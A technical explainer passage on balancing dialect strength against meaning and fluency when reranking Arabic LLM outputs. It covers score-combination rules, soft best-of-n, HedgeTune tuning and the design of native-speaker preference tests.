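Reranking by ADI2 likely carries a greater risk of selecting outputs with the wrong meaning than reranking by COMET. COMET lowers a translation's score for a wrong year, though not by enough, while ADI2 is calculated without the prompt or the source sentence.

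But the possible benefit may also be greater. Kovacs and colleagues started with a model that already translated fluently, so selection had little left to improve. A small Arabic model that keeps lapsing into MSA has an obvious fault, which ADI2 measures fairly well. The translation results therefore don't imply that dialect reranking will fail to please users.

The two kinds of score also make different errors, so each could catch some of the other's. In the Egyptian competition, systems that had probably conveyed the meaning in MSA got top scores on translation metrics, but MSA would have scored near zero on ALDi. In the passport example, the string of Syrian pleasantries ranked first on ADI2 but could have ranked last on a measure that compared the answer with the question.

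## How should a reranking rule balance dialect against meaning and fluency, and how is it checked?

A reranking rule should not let a strong dialect score compensate for a wrong meaning. Several simple rules prevent this if the system has a reasonable measure of meaning, and selecting less aggressively reduces the harm when that measure is poor. Automatic checks can expose some bad rules, but only a blind comparison by native speakers can show that people prefer the outputs a rule selects.

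### Rules for combining scores

The three invented translations of the pharmacy notice had ADI2 scores (*D*) of 0.06, 0.56 and 0.855. Suppose the reranker now also has a meaning score (*M*) for each: 0.90 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.30 for C, which got the opening hours wrong. It could combine them in four ways:

- **Weighted sum:** return the candidate with the highest *wD* + (1 − *w*)*M*, where *w* is the weight on dialect.
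- **Product:** return the candidate with the highest *D* × *M*.
- **Threshold, then rank:** discard every candidate with *M* below a limit *t*, then return the highest *D* among the rest.
- **Unbeaten set (or Pareto set):** discard a candidate if another is at least as good on both scores and better on one, and keep the rest.

| Rule | A | B | C | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADI2 alone | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.855 | C |
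| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.58 | B |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.8 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.74 | C |
| Product | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.26 | B |
| Threshold, *t* = 0.7 | 0.06 | 0.56 | discarded | B |

The weighted sum returns B for any *w* between about 0.09 and 0.65. Above that range it returns C, because enough extra dialect can offset any loss of meaning.

The product is stricter, since a score near zero on either measure brings the result close to zero. But it also carries over the country classifier's mistakes. In the earlier Syrian example, the answer in everyday wording had an ADI2 of 0.16, and the one full of Syrian-only words had 0.68. Even if the everyday answer had a perfect meaning score and the other had 0.30, the second would rank higher, by 0.20 to 0.16. Using the regional score would prevent this.

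With a threshold on meaning, a high dialect score cannot make up for a meaning score below the limit. Any limit above 0.30 and up to 0.85 leads to B. With a stricter limit, only A passes, and the user gets a text close to MSA. The weakness of a threshold is that small differences can decide the result. A limit of 0.70 rejects a candidate that scores 0.69 and accepts one that scores 0.70, although no meaning measure is that exact. The system also needs a fallback when every candidate fails, such as drawing more samples or returning the candidate with the best meaning score.

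The unbeaten set contains all three candidates, so it can't make the choice alone, but it helps show what the other rules miss. A fourth candidate with an ADI2 of 0.70 and a meaning score of 0.50 would also be in the set, because no other candidate beats it on both scores. No weighted sum would return it, because any weight that ranks it above B ranks C above it, but a threshold of 0.4 would.

Any of these rules can include fluency as a third weight, factor or threshold. Fluency is often estimated by the probability that a language model assigns to the text, but a model that tends to write MSA will usually assign a higher probability to MSA than to dialect.

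A developer could also reverse the threshold rule by requiring a minimum dialect score and then ranking the remaining candidates by meaning and fluency. With a minimum ADI2 of 0.5, this rule also returns B. Once a candidate passes the minimum, extra local words don't raise its rank, which fits the evidence that speakers don't want as much dialect as possible. ALDi or the regional score would be safer to use for the minimum than ADI2, which would reject the everyday Syrian answer.

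### Why do the scales matter?

The effect of a weight depends on how widely each score varies, and many automatic measures give nearly all outputs similar scores. Suppose the meaning measure ranked the three translations correctly but gave them close scores of 0.84, 0.835 and 0.78. With equal weights, C would then have the highest weighted sum, at 0.82 compared with 0.70 for B. It would also have the highest product, at 0.67 compared with 0.47.

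Standardising the scores fixes this. The system subtracts each measure's average and divides by its standard deviation, so both scores vary equally. B then wins at equal weights, whether or not the meaning scores were squeezed, and C wins only when the weight on dialect is above about 0.69.

However, standardising scores over the candidates for a single prompt can exaggerate trivial differences. Among twenty accurate translations, some would still get meaning scores well above average and others well below. Yu and colleagues avoided this in their work on mathematics problems by taking the average and spread from a separate set of answers.

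Averaging ranks avoids having to put the measures on a common scale, but it discards the size of the gaps between candidates. The order is C, B, A by dialect and A, B, C by meaning, so all three candidates have an average rank of 2. The ranks don't show that B is almost as accurate as A, which is the main reason to choose it. Exact ties are much rarer with 20 or more candidates and several measures, as in the translation ensembles.

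### Measuring meaning without favouring MSA

A reranker lacks the judgement of meaning that the reader supplies in the example. One substitute that takes little compute is to score each candidate by its chrF++ similarity to the others, as in MBR decoding. This works badly if most candidates are in MSA.

Suppose 15 of 20 candidates are in MSA and 5 are in Moroccan. Two candidates in the same variety have a similarity of 0.6, and two in different varieties have 0.3. If each candidate's average includes its perfect match with itself, an MSA candidate averages 0.545 and a Moroccan one 0.395. The Moroccan candidates average 0.15 lower because they are in the minority, regardless of their accuracy.

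How much this matters again depends on the scales. If the MSA candidates have an ADI2 of 0.06 and the Moroccan ones 0.56, adding the raw scores still ranks the Moroccan candidates higher. If chrF++ runs from 0 to 100 while ADI2 runs from 0 to 1, agreement almost entirely determines the ranking, and the MSA candidates come first. After standardising, the two scores cancel exactly at equal weights.

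Something like this may explain why the Maastricht system's combined rule lowered ADI2 below standard decoding on dialect prompts. Alali and Issam don't say how they combined the two scores, so this is only a possible reading. It also doesn't fit their translation results, where choosing by agreement alone did not lower ADI2. Perhaps the pull towards MSA is stronger in open-ended answers.

A developer could reduce the pull by discarding the MSA candidates first and measuring agreement only among the dialectal ones. If four of the five Moroccan translations had the pharmacy closing at nine and the fifth had it opening then, the fifth would tend to score lower, but measuring agreement can't catch a mistake that most candidates share.

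For translation, a quality estimation metric that compares the output with the source sentence is the more direct choice. In the Egyptian part of the 2025 translation competition, such metrics gave top scores to systems that had probably written MSA, so ranking by them is risky. Using one as a threshold is safer because it only has to separate acceptable translations from bad ones. A developer can test the threshold on human translations into the dialect. If a third of those fail, the threshold is too strict or the metric is unsuitable.

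For questions and requests, a language model can judge whether an answer does what the prompt asked. Al Kautsar and colleagues compared a judge model's ratings with human ratings for translations in Moroccan, Egyptian, Lebanese and Emirati Arabic. The average gap was mostly below one point for both adequacy and fluency. The gap was somewhat larger for Qwen3-8B, which translated worse than the other two models they checked. This is a drawback for reranking, where the judge is mainly used to detect bad outputs from a small model.

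### Selecting less strongly

If a score is only partly reliable, the simplest way to rely on it less is to draw fewer candidates. If one sample in 50 is strongly dialectal but wrong, going from 20 candidates to 5 cuts the chance of including one from 33% to 10%. If scores are normally distributed, picking the best of 5 still gives about 60% of the gain in score from picking the best of 20.

Soft best-of-*n*, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces, keeps all *n* candidates and draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores:

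P(candidate *i*) = exp(λ*s*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(λ*s*<sub>*j*</sub>)

With λ = 0, every candidate has the same chance. As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-*n*. (The paper itself uses a temperature, which is 1/λ.) For the pharmacy notice, with ADI2 as the score, the odds are:

| λ | A | B | C | Average ADI2 | Average meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.49 | 0.68 |
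| 1 | 21% | 34% | 46% | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 2% | 18% | 80% | 0.79 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.85 | 0.30 |

C is the most likely result at every λ above 0, because soft selection never changes the order of the scores. It makes a bad score less harmful without correcting it, and it also makes a good score less effective. With the product of ADI2 and meaning as the score and λ = 5, B is selected 69% of the time, but the customer still gets the wrong opening hours 23% of the time. With a low λ, some users will get the MSA text that reranking was meant to avoid.

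Soft best-of-*n* limits how often rare failures are returned. For a score between 0 and 1, it can't make any answer more than *e*<sup>λ</sup> times as likely, however many candidates there are. In the earlier example, 1% of samples were nonsense with the highest score, and best-of-100 returned nonsense 63% of the time. With λ = 1, soft best-of-*n* would return nonsense at most 2.7% of the time.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* supports its method mainly with theory. For a given KL divergence from the model, there is an ideal way to reweight the model's answers that gives the highest average score. The paper proves that soft best-of-*n* approaches this ideal as *n* grows. For scores between 0 and 1, the KL divergence between the two is at most sinh²(λ/2)/*n*. With 20 candidates, this bound is 0.014 nats at λ = 1 but 1.8 at λ = 5, so the guarantee is weak when selection is strong.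 It also covers only the score, so an ideal trade-off between ADI2 and divergence can still be a poor one for a reader.

Khalaf and colleagues propose a variant, Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates for each prompt and returns the top scorer. Its divergence is within 0.007 nats of the ideal, and it has one setting to tune instead of two. But true quality still rose and then fell, as it did under best-of-*n*, so the setting still has to be chosen correctly.

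### Finding the setting with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, also by Khalaf and colleagues, estimates how strong the selection should be. It needs a set of outputs with both the proxy score and a measure of true quality. It converts the proxy scores to ranks from 0 to 1 and looks for the point at which stronger selection stops improving quality. With *q*(*u*) as the average true quality at rank *u*, the best *n* satisfies

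∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> *q*(*u*) (1 + *n* ln *u*) *u*<sup>*n*−1</sup> d*u* = 0

For soft best-of-*n*, the program raises λ if higher-ranked candidates are still better among those the system is likely to return.

In a toy example from the paper, quality is proportional to *u*<sup>12</sup>(1 − *u*), where *u* is the score's percentile as a fraction, so quality is highest at about the 92nd percentile. On a scale where the best possible answer has a quality of 1, average quality is 0.19 for a random sample, peaks at 0.68 with 12 or 13 candidates, and falls to 0.27 with 100. HedgeTune found this peak exactly.

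In the team's experiment with the top scores reversed, soft best-of-*n* with the right λ improved expected quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-*n* once there were roughly 50 candidates, even when only the top 5% of scores were wrong.

Their more realistic test used 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. A reward model trained on human preferences defined true quality, and much smaller models trained on its choices served as proxies. With a well-chosen λ, quality stayed near its peak as *n* grew instead of falling. The proxies failed more often when they had less training data or when a quarter of their training labels were flipped. In some runs the proxy was misleading from the start, so the best setting was λ = 0, which means no selection.

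The method has two main limits. First, its theorem that quality has at most one peak doesn't cover soft best-of-*n*, where Khalaf and colleagues also ran into numerical problems. Second, someone has to supply the true quality scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a language model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use, but a judge that fails to notice garbled Moroccan would make HedgeTune choose the wrong setting.

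The developer has to choose carefully which outputs people rate. A random sample of 200 answers contains only about 10 from the top 5%, where most best-of-20 winners fall. A better plan would be to sample 100 answers to each of 50 prompts and have speakers rate the ones ranked 1st, 3rd, 10th, 30th and 60th. This gives 250 ratings, mostly of answers near the top. The result would hold only for the model, dialect and kind of request tested.

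### Penalising unfamiliar answers

The penalty that kept accuracy from collapsing in the mathematics test of Yu and colleagues starts from the idea that a scoring model is least reliable on text unlike what it has seen. They trained a small network *P* to predict the scoring model's internal representation *T* of ordinary answers. On an unusual answer the prediction is poor, and the system subtracts the error from the score:

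adjusted score = *s*(*y*) − λ‖*P*(*y*) − *T*(*y*)‖²

In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a word problem first among 1,000. Adding the penalty dropped it to 996th.

The table gives accuracy with 512 candidates on school mathematics, harder mathematics and a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor only on answers to school mathematics.

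| Selected by | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

On the two harder sets, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most ordinary-looking answer. The penalty therefore can't make up for a score that is badly wrong. Yu and colleagues also discuss an earlier method that keeps the whole distribution of answers close to the model's own. It stops quality from falling but rarely beats best-of-*n* with a well-chosen *n*.

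A penalty for unusual answers can work against dialect reranking, because the predictor behind it learns from the model's own typical answers. If those are in MSA, the penalty lowers the score of good Syrian, and ranking by the penalty alone would select MSA nearly every time. A developer could instead train the predictor on dialect text by native speakers, so that the penalty applies to incoherent strings of dialect words but not to normal dialect. No experiment described here has tried that.

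### Using several classifiers

A system can also require several dialect classifiers to agree. The NADI model gave B a Moroccan probability of 0.80 and C 0.90. Suppose a second country classifier gives them 0.75 and 0.40. If the system uses the lower probability for each output, B has a dialect score of 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.53 and C has 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38, so B wins. If it uses the average, C still wins, by 0.62 to 0.54. Taking the minimum protects better against one classifier's overestimates, but it also rejects good text that either classifier fails to recognise.

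Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), whom Yu and colleagues cite, studied the same idea with reward models and concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Adding more dialect classifiers reduces errors about dialect, but it doesn't help detect errors in meaning. If C really is excellent Moroccan with the wrong opening hours, every dialect classifier should score it highly.

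### Automatic checks

The first check is a dialect classifier that played no part in the selection, like the one Painter and colleagues used for English. For Arabic, the multi-label model by Mekky and colleagues is a candidate, but they used ALDi scores to combine its training labels, so it may share some of ADI2's errors. The NUS-IDS team's Llama classifier is probably more independent of the two MARBERT models.

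A meaning measure can also serve as a check only if neither it nor any closely related measure is used to select outputs. For translation, bilingual readers can rate a sample under the rules of *Alexandria*, which treat meaning and dialect separately. Simple programs can look for changed numbers and missing names.

Copying needs its own check. The AMIYA organisers deleted copied prompts before scoring, but this doesn't remove close paraphrases, which a program can flag for a person to read. The raters considered copying when scoring fluency, and an answer that only repeated the prompt was supposed to get 2 out of 5.

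Reporting ADI2 separately for English prompts also helps, because they contain no dialect to copy. In Robinson and colleagues' breakdown, the Maastricht system's Moroccan ADI2 was 87.8% on one set of dialect prompts but 44.8% on English ones. This gap doesn't prove copying, since a prompt in Moroccan also encourages a model to answer in Moroccan. But a developer who looked only at the first figure would expect too much from the system when users write in English.

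### Comparing outputs with native speakers

The main test should compare the same model with and without reranking. For each prompt, the model writes 100 answers. The baseline is one of them chosen at random, and the reranked answers are the highest-scoring ones among the first 5, the first 20 and all 100. The baseline and reranked answers then come from the same sampling method, which the Maastricht comparison did not ensure.

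Native speakers should see two answers side by side, in random order and without labels, and say which is more natural in their dialect, which better does what the prompt asked, and which they would rather receive. C could win if speakers judged only naturalness, and the developer wouldn't know what to fix if speakers gave only their overall preference. When both methods return the same answer, the pair counts as a tie and nobody needs to read it, which happens a quarter of the time when the best of 5 is compared with the best of 20.

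The number of pairs depends on how small a preference the test should detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true preference *p* at the 5% significance level, the test needs about

*N* = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5) ]²

untied pairs.

| True preference among untied pairs | Untied pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 70–30 | 47 |
| 60–40 | 194 |
| 55–45 | about 780 |

Ties increase the number of comparisons needed. When Painter and colleagues tested GRPO, speakers called 70 of 150 comparisons a tie. At that rate, getting 194 untied pairs would take about 360 comparisons. That test had 22 to 32 untied judgements per variety, so it had less than about a 20% chance of detecting a 60–40 preference.

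The formula also assumes that pairs are independent. Two speakers' judgments of the same pair are not independent, and neither are judgments of several pairs from one prompt. It is better to use more prompts and divide them among several speakers, with some overlap to measure how often the speakers agree. Testing three values of *n* also makes it more likely that at least one result will appear significant by chance. Dividing the 5% significance level by three corrects for this and raises the requirement from 194 to about 260 untied pairs for each value.

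A preference test can miss rare but serious errors. People might prefer the reranked answers 60–40 even if one in 30 contained dangerous information. So speakers should also mark every answer that fails completely or gets an important fact wrong. If they find none in 200 reranked answers, the true rate of such failures is probably below 1.5%.

Different results call for different repairs:

| Result as *n* grows | Likely cause | What to change |
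|---|---|---|
| ADI2 rises, the held-out classifier's score doesn't | Selection favours errors specific to ADI2 | Add or replace classifiers |
| Both scores rise, speakers hear no more dialect | The classifiers share errors | Retrain on texts that speakers have labelled |
| Speakers hear more dialect but prefer the baseline | The rule gives too little weight to meaning or fluency | Raise the threshold or change the weights |
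| Speakers prefer best-of-5 but not best-of-100 | Selection is too strong | Use a smaller *n* or λ |

The first three rows are cases of proxy gaming. In the fourth, selection helps up to a point and the gaming begins beyond it.

### Who should set the balance?

How much loss of meaning to accept for a more natural dialect depends on what the text is for, so no formula can settle it. In a casual chat about food, many people would accept a small error in exchange for an answer that sounds like their own dialect. For the pharmacy notice, a meaning threshold of 0.88 might be right, although only A passes it and customers would then read something close to MSA. A translator of medical instructions might set the threshold even higher.

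The people who will read the answers should therefore have the main say in setting the weights, separately for each dialect and type of request. They can do this by choosing between answers. Preferring B to C implies that *w* is below 0.65, and preferring B to A implies that it is above 0.09. A few hundred such choices would narrow the range considerably, and a developer could fit the weights to them. The developer should then test the weights on new prompts, since they will fit the old ones too well.

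Speakers will disagree about the right balance, and averaging their preferred weights can hide a group that the rule serves badly, such as people who find heavy local slang hard to read. A threshold is easier to discuss with speakers than a weight, because the developer can show them examples just above and just below it and ask whether it is in the right place. The developer also has to allow for individual users' needs, since the same person may want Syrian Arabic for a chat and MSA for a letter to the passport office.
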